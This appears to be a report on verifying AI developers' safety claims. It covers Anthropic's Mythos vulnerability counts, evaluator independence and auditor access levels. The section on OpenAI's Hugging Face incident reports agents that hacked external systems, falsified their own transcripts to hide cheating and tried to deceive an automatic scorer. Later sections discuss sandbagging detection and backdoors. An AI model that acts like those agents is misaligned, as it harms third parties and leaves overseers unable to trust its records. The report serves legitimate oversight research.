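Within a week of the launch, the security blog flyingpenguin published a long attack, *The Boy That Cried Mythos*. It correctly points out that the card's seven pages on cybersecurity have no count of zero-days, no list of entries in CVE (the public catalogue of software flaws) and no false-positive rate.

Anthropic's documents refute other objections in the blog. The technical post repeats the "thousands" figure under 26 names, although the blog argued that the company's researchers had not put their names to it. The card compares Mythos Preview with earlier models on each of its benchmarks, although the blog claimed it had no baseline for comparison. Anthropic's corrections of grading errors on one benchmark, which the blog suspected of favouring the company, raised the already published scores of older models and so made the new one look like less of an advance.

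The blog is more persuasive about the Firefox test. It read the card's charts as showing that Mythos Preview's success rate fell from 72.4 to 4.4 percent once Anthropic removed the two easiest flaws, and concluded that the model was then no better than the older Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic read the same chart differently, noting that Mythos Preview could exploit four distinct flaws while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably. On either reading, the test measures skill at exploiting flaws and gives no evidence about skill at finding them.

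Tom's Hardware called the launch a sales pitch and objected that the claim of thousands of severe flaws rested on 198 manual reviews. This describes the severity claim fairly, and Carlini and colleagues had made the extrapolation openly. The article's contrast between the "thousands" and the roughly 600 crashes and 10 severe results from a separate benchmark is less fair, because that benchmark used a single run at each starting point and Anthropic had not used it to count zero-days.

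Critics also pointed to a commercial motive, though a motive doesn't show whether the flaws exist. According to flyingpenguin, $100 million of the $104 million Anthropic had committed to Project Glasswing was credits for using Anthropic's own model.

Anthropic replied that publishing unfixed flaws would help attackers, and that maintainers would see the reports in private. That is a good reason to withhold the details of a flaw, but a poor one to withhold a false-positive rate or a breakdown by severity, which would not help an attacker. Anthropic published both in May. Partners could see flaws in their own products, but flyingpenguin noted that none of their launch statements confirmed a specific flaw.

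### What outsiders could check later

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had access to the model and published its own results in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, which focused on industrial equipment.

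The simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. In May, AISI tested a newer version, which completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). These tests are good evidence that the model can carry out attacks, but they can't confirm how many zero-days Anthropic had found.

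The public learned of the partners' results mainly through Anthropic, which reported in its May update that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla's result is the easiest to check because Firefox is open source, whereas partners can repair closed-source products without telling anyone.

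Open-source software has a public record. Anthropic (2026) reported on its dashboard that by 2 November it had sent 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 projects, and that 629 had a fix. One was a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. The totals include findings by other Claude models, so they don't measure what Mythos Preview achieved alone.

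VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, had been counting too. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) concentrated on the dashboard's ledger, which lists findings one by one. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the full count:

| Status in the ledger, 2 November 2026 | Findings |
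|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

VulnCheck was unfair to compare the 217 fixes with the 37,966 findings in Anthropic's headline total and call the result a "staggering failure". The larger number covers every possible flaw Claude had suggested before anyone reviewed it, and maintainers can't fix flaws that haven't been reported to them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of the count, found VulnCheck's figures accurate but noted that Anthropic's own total for fixes was 629, about 12 percent of the findings maintainers had received. VulnCheck had also traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, so 217 is clearly too low as a count of confirmed flaws.

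Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, although VulnCheck also took the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. The duplicates are still a problem for Anthropic, because they make up more than a fifth of the ledger and the headline total may be inflated in the same way. Other people did sometimes find flaws first, since Garrity, who writes VulnCheck's analyses, found 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

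Only two of the 442 flaws had led to known attacks, and VulnCheck treated this as evidence against the danger Anthropic had announced. This is weak evidence. Anthropic had kept the model away from most attackers and reported the flaws privately, so attacks on them would probably have been rare even if the model was as dangerous as Anthropic believed.

VulnCheck had a better argument about quality. Anthropic's dashboard gives a true-positive rate of 94.2 percent, but this covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed, about a sixth of the total. It also counts as true positives real flaws that someone had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic admitted in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it lacked the staff to validate the rest. By November it had sent maintainers 3,225 findings without an independent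 check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he assessed or published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low severity and nine were still undecided.

### Which claims survived

| Anthropic's claim in April | Position by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| The model finds serious flaws that people had missed for decades | Confirmed for individual flaws, where anyone can inspect the fix |
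| It can carry out long attacks by itself | Confirmed by AISI for networks without active defenders |
| It had found thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws | Narrowed to 1,094 that reviewers had confirmed in open-source software by May, plus an estimate for the rest |
| Experts agree exactly with 89 percent of its severity ratings | Narrowed to 62 percent at most in the larger review |
| The flaws affect every major operating system and browser | Still mostly the developer's word for closed-source products, which the ledger leaves out |
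| Almost all the discoveries needed no human help after the first prompt | Still the developer's word |

The judgement that the model was too dangerous to release is also still Anthropic's own. In its May update, the company wrote that no developer, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for models of this kind. Eighteen days later it released Fable 5, a successor, to the general public with new filters. The filters may have improved enough in that time to justify the release, but Anthropic had not said in April what standard they would have to meet.

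OpenAI had faced similar suspicion in 2019, when it withheld the largest version of GPT-2, a model that generated text, because of fears about fake news, spam and impersonation. It released a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Outsiders could study the smaller versions to estimate how much more dangerous the largest might be, and two graduate students at Brown University built their own copy of the largest version before OpenAI released it. Anthropic did not release a smaller version of Mythos Preview to the public, but its claim was easier to check in one respect, because it concerned software flaws, which either exist or don't, whereas nobody could point to a specific harm that GPT-2 was certain to cause.

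### How readers found errors in the card

Soon after the card appeared, a reader noticed that Mythos Preview had the highest score, 80 percent, on a chart labeled "Dishonesty rate", although the title and context suggested that the chart measured honesty. The reader asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for problems in the card's charts, and it listed this one first. A chart of how often models invent tools or documents seemed to have the same fault.

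The 80 percent was almost certainly an honesty rate. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of outside notes on the card, reports it as the rate at which the model rejected false premises in questions, up from 76 percent for Opus 4.6. The wrong label made Anthropic's model look worse than it was, so the error was probably accidental. Readers could catch it because the title, label, scores and explanation that Anthropic published contradicted one another. If the company had written only that honesty had improved, outsiders could not have found a mistake.

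Even when a developer publishes a detailed report, readers can't catch every error. The day after publication, Anthropic removed a quotation from the card because the words came from Opus 4.6, not Mythos Preview. A reader could hardly have known this without the original transcript. Anthropic also corrected its account of work by Eleos AI Research, an outside group that had examined the model's welfare, to match the latest version of the group's report. Few readers outside Eleos could have spotted that error.

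Two days later, Anthropic made a more serious correction in a companion document, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). It clarified that its staged attacks on its monitoring system had covered one key component, not the full system. This narrowed a claim about a safeguard. Outsiders had no way to discover the limitation themselves and learned of it only because Anthropic publishes a list of its changes.

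### Proving a secret finding later

A developer can prove that it knew about a flaw on a certain date without revealing the flaw. It writes a full description, d, and runs it through a hash function, H, which turns any document into a short string of characters:

h = H(d)

The developer immediately publishes a cryptographic hash of a document describing the flaw, then publishes the document once the flaw has a fix. Anyone can then hash the document and check that the result matches. In practice, nobody can work backwards from the hash to the description, and the developer can't find a different document with the same hash.

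Carlini and colleagues published such hashes in April for flaws and attacks they could not yet describe. They promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. Anthropic later extended the method to thousands of findings in its ledger. Each hash covers the flaw's location, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings at the time, so Anthropic can't improve its description afterwards without detection.

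A hash doesn't prove that the description is true. As Carlini and colleagues admit, the file behind it could even be empty. A developer could also publish hashes of a thousand guesses and reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic's ledger guards against this fairly well because it keeps every hash and marks the withdrawn ones, so outsiders can count the failures.

The dates are less reliable. They come from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day a hash was published. By early September, the ledger had received only two bulk updates. An outsider can be sure only that a finding existed by the day its hash appeared. Publishing each hash on the day of discovery, or registering it with an independent timestamping service, would solve this.

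Another option is to show the complete list confidentially to a trusted body, such as a national cybersecurity agency, which would test the flaws and publish only totals. The six outside firms already do similar work, but Anthropic hires them and publishes the results itself. The list of unfixed flaws would also be a valuable target for thieves, and some software companies would not trust a government to hold it without using it for spying.

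Random sampling would reduce that risk. The developer would first publish a hash of every finding, so that it could not swap in better reports later. An outsider would then choose 200 findings at random for confidential inspection, and the developer could not know in advance which ones. Suppose the outsider sampled the 6,202 flaws that the model had rated high or critical in May, and found that 150 of the 200 deserved the rating. The share for the whole list would then probably lie between 69 and 81 percent, or roughly 4,300 to 5,000 flaws. Anthropic's contractors had reviewed almost 200 reports by launch day, so having an outsider choose the reports at random would have added hardly any work.

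## What makes an outside evaluator independent

The six firms that checked Anthropic's software flaws were outsiders, but Anthropic hired them, sent them the reports and published the totals itself. Independence is an evaluator's freedom from the developer's influence, and it depends on the answers to five questions:

- Who selects the evaluator?
- Who pays?
- Who sets the scope, meaning the questions and the period that the evaluator may examine?
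- Who controls the method?
- Who decides what the evaluator publishes?

An evaluator can be free of the developer on four of these and still fail the public on the fifth.

### How an outside test can fail

The UK's AI Security Institute is funded by the government and designs its own tests, but that independence did not help in September 2026, when it had no access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Outside evaluation can also fail less visibly, if a developer picks the evaluator it expects to be least demanding. In the browser example, a clean result from the weak test was far less reassuring than one from the sound test, which detects the ability 90 percent of the time.

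An evaluator that depends on one company's contracts has an obvious incentive to keep them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes less obvious ties. Many people with the skills to test AI models used to work for the developers and may still hold shares they can't yet sell. Others may hope for a job at a company they are assessing.

A narrow scope can make an honest answer misleading. If a developer asks only whether its filter blocks known jailbreaks, the evaluator may truthfully report that it does without mentioning that the filter isn't running on half of the company's systems.

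The developer's influence over method often depends on whose tests the evaluator uses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, distinguishes "confirmation", in which outsiders check the developer's tests and reasoning, from "robustness" assessments, in which they apply their own methods. A confirmatory review can catch a scoring error or a weak inference. But it works within the developer's framework, so it may well miss a danger that the framework leaves out.

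An evaluation in the summer of 2026 was strong on independence of payment and method but gave the public no information about the model's safety. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on questions that Google could not see. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI took no compensation, graded the answers itself and gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a safety score. The partners wanted to demonstrate the technique rather than hide a result, but a developer could use the same terms to keep a bad result private.

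Control over publication is more harmful when the developer also controls selection. Suppose a company hires three evaluators, each with the sound test from the browser example, and may block any report it dislikes. If the model has the dangerous ability and the tests' errors are independent, the chance that at least one evaluator reports a clean result is

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271

A model without the ability will almost always get at least one clean result. A reader who sees one clean report and doesn't know about the other two evaluators will estimate about a 4 percent chance that the model has the ability. The estimate should be about 10 percent, even though all three evaluators were competent and honest.

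### Evidence from pollution audits

The best evidence that it matters who chooses and pays an evaluator comes from factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires plants with a high potential for pollution to submit audits by private firms, and each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state regulator to change this for a randomly chosen group of about half of 473 plants, while the rest kept the old system.

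The experiment ran for two years. In the reformed group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of the plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). Repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing numbers that would pass. Auditors in the reformed group were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors can't fully explain the improvement.

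Emissions from plants in the reformed group also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The effect is modest, but the experiment changed only the auditors' terms of work, not the pollution limits.

The reforms were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or repeat measurements. This matters for AI because some of the reforms would be hard to copy. A technician can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant against a legal limit, but dangerous capabilities often have no agreed measure, and a developer may have changed the model or its filters by the time anyone repeats the test. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many competing auditors, whereas there are only a handful of leading AI developers and few organisations that can test their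 models, so there would be few possible pairings to assign at random.

The threat of punishment probably also helped reduce pollution. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, so owners had reason to fear an accurate report. An AI evaluator's report may have no such consequence.

Many AI evaluators are non-profits whose staff worry about the technology and would lose their reputation if they hid a danger. It is reasonable to expect less outright falsehood from them than from Gujarat's auditors, who sold cheap certificates to factory owners. But medical research shows that a sponsor can influence results without anyone falsifying a number.

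The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by sponsor. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27 percent more likely than other studies to report favourable results and 34 percent more likely to draw favourable conclusions. Yet the sponsored studies did no worse on standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which keeps participants and researchers from knowing who received which treatment.

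Companies may sponsor trials of drugs that are more likely to work, which would explain part of the gap between the results of sponsored and independent trials. They can also compare a drug with a weak rival or a badly dosed one, or leave an unwelcome trial unpublished. Every step of the published trial may still be sound. An AI developer can influence an evaluation in the same way by setting its scope and publication terms, and someone who checks only the method won't notice.

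### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, to examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own account. It discloses the terms of the work in unusual detail, so a reader can apply all five questions to it.

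OpenAI selected the investigators. It did not pay them, in line with METR's standard policy, but it gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000 at the usual price.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six closely followed questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI also set the period covered, from 26 June to 13 July. The agents continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after that, but the investigation did not cover this. It also did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's response, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or how the behaviour had arisen in training.

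The three investigators chose their own analyses, but they worked on data that OpenAI had gathered. They had planned to spend two days on site. By the end of a second visit they had about 285 transcripts of individual agents' work, and METR's checks suggested that these covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the checks, estimated the share at roughly 30 percent, and invited the team back for another two days to work with a much fuller set. The team ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, which covered just over 90 percent of the activity on the agents' message board.

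The team learned only on its third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. A report written after two days, without the extra days, would have missed this. OpenAI deserves credit for the invitation, but it was under no obligation to extend it.

The investigators also had so much material that they had to leave most of the reading to AI. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that the model had lied. Human researchers checked what they could. This weakness in the method does not reflect on the investigators' honesty, and with six days on site they had little alternative.

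OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from over 100 in the private version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also cut some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR marked the cuts and stated on the first page that, apart from the cuts it had noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. If OpenAI had insisted on hiding something important, METR could have changed that statement to warn readers.

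The investigators also edited the "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" after OpenAI commented. They wrote that they stood by their substantive conclusions, but admitted they worried that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents, and that this worry had affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing. METR had refused OpenAI's money but still felt pressure to keep the company willing to cooperate.

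### What the outside report added

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, compares the two accounts and credits the outside investigators with finding that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators also described in detail how agents tried to conceal their cheating. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' actions, although the examples the team found were small experiments.

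METR searched the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human. It found between three and six, but none of them did it. This finding is useful to anyone who hopes AI agents will report one another's misconduct.

OpenAI's and METR's reports emphasized different motives for the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) named attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver. METR concluded that the agents already knew how to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. OpenAI's post gives much of the same explanation in a later passage about agents' attempts to pass the scorer. METR's report therefore contradicted OpenAI less than it corrected the popular impression that the agents were trying to steal an answer key.

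Forlini noticed that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents. METR did not publish it either, but reported that OpenAI had told the agents to use only one specified flaw in the target software, and that they would fail if they used any other approach. This rules out the idea that OpenAI had told them to attack anything they could reach.

OpenAI is the only source for what caused the behaviour. The company wrote that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the behaviour "was subsequently reinforced". This may be the most important finding for preventing another incident, and it was outside the investigators' scope. Michael Chen, a science adviser to California's emergency services office, responded to the reports by calling for a "third-party deep dive" into the misalignment findings, according to MINT Research.

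OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company also engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. OpenAI reported the results of CrowdStrike's work itself, whereas METR published under its own name, said what OpenAI had cut and listed what it had not examined. METR's report therefore deserves considerably more weight. The agreed exclusions are probably a bigger problem for readers than OpenAI's edits, because the published findings are embarrassing to the company anyway.

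### The offer of embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies, with access similar to an employee's. Evaluators who work inside a developer for a long period are called embedded evaluators. They could follow a model through training, which a team that arrives for a few days after an incident can't do.

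The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and AVERI, replied with an open letter on 18 September. Its dozens of signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the signatories asked for the same access as a company's internal assessors, a direct route to its board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation. They also wanted each company to admit several evaluators with different specialities and points of view, which would make it harder for the company to rely on a single friendly evaluator.

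Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI had also endorsed "editorial independence".

OpenAI published principles for outside assessments on 22 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that assessors would examine safety cases covering everything from training to public release, including whether training methods reward deception. This last question is close to the subject that the scope agreed in July excluded from METR's investigation. OpenAI wrote that assessors should be able to "reach their own conclusions about the effectiveness of our safeguards".

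The terms for publication were more cautious. A developer would have time to fix problems before the assessor published them, and could request redactions. A delay with an end date makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit. A right to request redactions gives a developer less control than OpenAI had in August, when it could make them itself, but only if the assessor can refuse.

On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the private talks. According to Radar Digital's summary of the story, *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), the editorial restrictions were still part of the negotiations up to October, after the public promises.

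Radar Digital reported that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, while OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information. The right to approve a report threatens independence more than the right to cut text from it. METR could mark a deleted sentence and tell readers whether it mattered, but a report that a company refuses to approve may go unpublished without readers knowing it existed.

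A developer would gain little from the power to block an outside evaluator's report if it had to announce every evaluation at the start, because readers could then treat a missing report as unfavorable.

Reuters described the talks as unresolved. In November METR published its report on the pace of AI research inside Anthropic, so substantial outside findings could still reach the public. But one published report does not show who would have made the final decision if Anthropic had objected to it.

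### Trade secrets and rival companies

These demands reflect the companies' reasonable concern that an embedded evaluator might see training methods that were expensive to develop and take them to a competitor. Reuters' sources said the precautions under discussion included having the developer's employees watch evaluators as they worked and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

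Watching the evaluators would make it harder for them to copy secrets, but it could also discourage staff from speaking openly. METR's investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and found them forthcoming. Employees with something awkward to report might be less forthcoming in front of a colleague whose job is to protect the company.

The ban on working for two companies would be mild if it applied only to individuals. A person could finish working for Anthropic, wait a few months and start working for OpenAI, while colleagues at the same organisation worked for other developers. If the ban applied to whole organisations, each evaluator would depend on one developer, which is one of the risks Koivula and Tlaie warn about. It would also stop evaluators from learning how companies compare, and there aren't enough qualified organisations for every developer to have several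 of its own.

The hardest disputes are over information that is both valuable to a rival and relevant to safety. A source who knew of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that such information leads to arguments and redactions. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, details of how OpenAI trained the main model could help a competitor, but they could also explain why its agents behaved so badly. A rule that simply protects "trade secrets" can't resolve that conflict. A neutral referee could decide which details to withhold, as long as the evaluator remained free to publish the conclusion those details supported.

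Keeping some scrutiny inside the company may also have benefits. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, noted that internal evaluations are more mature than outside ones, and that pressure to open them to outsiders may make companies less rigorous in examining themselves. Employees may write more freely about a failure if they don't expect to see it in the news. The agency still concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, partly because companies may go easier on themselves. A developer can continue frank internal reviews while letting outsiders check its most important claims.

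### Who should pay

Evaluators can get their money in several ways, and each of them leaves a different opening for influence.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays and chooses | The developer | The evaluator needs repeat business |
| Developer pays but does not choose | A regulator or other third party | Someone must set a fair fee and run the selection |
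| Developers pay into a common fund | The fund | Developers may gain influence over the fund |
| Government pays | A public agency, if it has access | Politics can decide what gets tested |
| Donors pay | The evaluator and the developer, by agreement | Money is limited and unpredictable |

The first arrangement is the simplest, and the developer can quickly find someone with the right expertise. Gujarat's auditors also worked this way before the reform. Koivula and Tlaie cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud when auditing the energy company Enron while earning millions from Enron in consulting fees.

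Brundage has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". Evaluators would then not need to please a particular client, and the companies that create the risk would still pay for the evaluation. The fee has to be fixed in advance, because an evaluator that must negotiate it with the developer again has some reason to please that developer.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would both select and pay evaluators. Each leading company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimated in 2025 at $10 million to $50 million a year. At usual prices, $10 million would cover the computing for 25 investigations like METR's at OpenAI, excluding salaries. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and evaluators would rotate between companies after a set period.

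The difficulty would be who controls the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to convene the founding members and supply the first money. But the forum represents the developers, and its own report describes them engaging outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the timing and depth to the company under review. A fund run the same way could pay evaluators generously but never assign them work that is inconvenient for developers.

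Government funding protects an evaluator from commercial pressure but not from political pressure. The White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the UK institute until US testing was complete, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the institute's work. A government may also be one of the developer's largest customers, or want its own country's companies to stay ahead.

Donations have filled much of the gap so far, although Koivula and Tlaie consider them too unreliable to support the whole field. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from several of them, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. METR has a similar policy. Free credits are less corrupting than a salary because an evaluator can spend them only on running models, but they are still worth a lot. Without them, METR would have needed another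 $400,000 for six days of work or had to read far fewer transcripts.

In a reply on X quoted by MINT Research, Brundage wrote that he was most confident that evaluators need an explicit policy, since they could otherwise drift into taking developers' money and lowering their standards. But none of these arrangements gives an evaluator a right of access. METR took no fee from OpenAI and still had to consider whether an unwelcome report would mean that it, or another evaluator, wasn't invited next time.

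## What an outside evaluator must be able to see

Without a third visit, which OpenAI allowed, METR's investigators would not have learned that the company's agents had falsified their own transcripts. Even an independent evaluator can miss the most important fact if it is in a record nobody opened.

The access an evaluator needs depends on the claim it is checking. Anyone with an account can test whether Fable 5.1 refuses to help with a dangerous virus. To test whether the model could help if it didn't refuse, an evaluator needs a version without safeguards. To confirm Anthropic's report that monitoring caught misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs, an evaluator needs the company's logs, because no test of the model can verify that figure.

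*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares the forms of access a developer can give. More access can correct evaluations that missed or overstated a danger, but it also puts more of the developer's secrets at risk.

### A scale of access

Testing the public product exposes almost none of those secrets. It can show that a safeguard fails, but the safeguards hide what the model underneath can do, and the results come too late to affect the release. Developers also limit how many requests an account can send, which matters when failures are rare. Suppose a filter lets through one dangerous request in 1,000. The chance that a tester sends 500 independent requests without seeing a failure is

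0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

and it takes about 3,000 requests to bring that down to 5 percent.

An evaluator needs a version of the model without safety training, and permission to switch the filters off, to tell whether the model is unable to do a task or is refusing. The evaluator should also test with the filters on, or it may raise a false alarm about help that no customer could get. The unprotected version would be useful to attackers, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could use it in a cyberattack. Notes on how testers got past a filter would also be dangerous if they leaked.

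The full text of the model's reasoning helps explain a low score. If the model worked out an answer and then decided not to give it, the score understates its ability. The text can also correct a false alarm, for example by showing that a suspicious action resulted from a misunderstanding. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) warns that rivals could use large amounts of this text to train imitations of the model.

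An evaluator who can only send requests and read what comes back has black-box access. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, and often the chance to train the model further. For example, a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every token it might write next. An evaluator who can see those probabilities can calculate how likely the model is to give a particular dangerous answer, made up of the tokens a₁ to aₙ:

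P(answer) = P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁) × … × P(aₙ | a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

An evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token can calculate how likely the model is to give a particular dangerous answer. The evaluator has to write the answer out first, but doesn't have to wait for the model to produce it by chance, which might take thousands of attempts. The same probabilities can reveal the model's size and parts of its design.

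Further training can reveal an ability that a model is hiding. The UK's AI Security Institute compared ten ways of detecting deliberate underperformance (*Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, 2025). The resulting paper, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, reports that prompting did not reliably reveal the hidden ability, but training the model on a single correct demonstration of the task did. The training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was deliberately underperforming.

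White-box access lets the evaluator see and change everything inside the model. It can expose abilities that no prompt brings out, and Apollo Research called for it in May 2026 because models recognise when they are being tested. It also carries the greatest risk to trade secrets, since an evaluator might reconstruct parts of the model. An interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers reduces that risk. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box methods on a closed model.

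Evaluators can also ask for the model's training history. Versions saved during training, called checkpoints, can show that a worrying behaviour appeared and later stopped being visible. The training data and the rewards (scores that rate the model's attempts during training) can show where a behaviour came from. If a developer says it removed material on dangerous viruses, an evaluator can check the data for anything it missed. If the data include the answers to a test, a high score may be a false alarm, because the model could have memorised them.

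A model's training data and rewards are close to a recipe for it. Charnock and colleagues found no sign that any developer had given evaluators more than an outline of its training data. EleutherAI, a research group, and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, have demonstrated a way for outsiders to query a private training set, which might make fuller access acceptable.

Logs of internal use can show an evaluator that a safeguard protects customers but not the company's own systems, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They can also show how often an alarming incident occurred, which helps the evaluator judge how serious it was. But the evaluator may also learn about unreleased products and unfixed weaknesses in the company's security.

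The widest access includes staff and records of management decisions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors read release checklists and decision records, and ask employees whether the company follows its own rules. This can reveal that a company doesn't follow a written policy, or that a decision that looked odd had a good reason. It also risks discouraging frank internal discussion and exposing legally sensitive material.

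Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that "these auditors need access to people, primarily". But working closely with staff may make it harder for auditors to criticise them. The law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that giving auditors a desk among the employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

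These forms of access can rarely substitute for one another. An evaluator who has read all the training data but can only query the model may still miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit also need to know how much the auditor had to rely on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to express this.

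Advocates of company-wide audits argue that an audit can be right about the system it covered and still mislead people about the risk. The auditor may examine the flagship product while an internal version has broader permissions. The company may change a filter after the test. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as when a model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat runs inside software that chains many steps. Thieves may also be able to steal the model's weights from a poorly guarded server, even if the product itself is well protected.

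| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system through an interface, with reasoning text and filters on or off; some internal documents | Most of what the company says, including about its training and other systems | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system |
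| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, safety cases, past incidents, staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't deceiving the auditor | The company's own tests give the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has carried out no large undisclosed training run, and earlier findings still hold |
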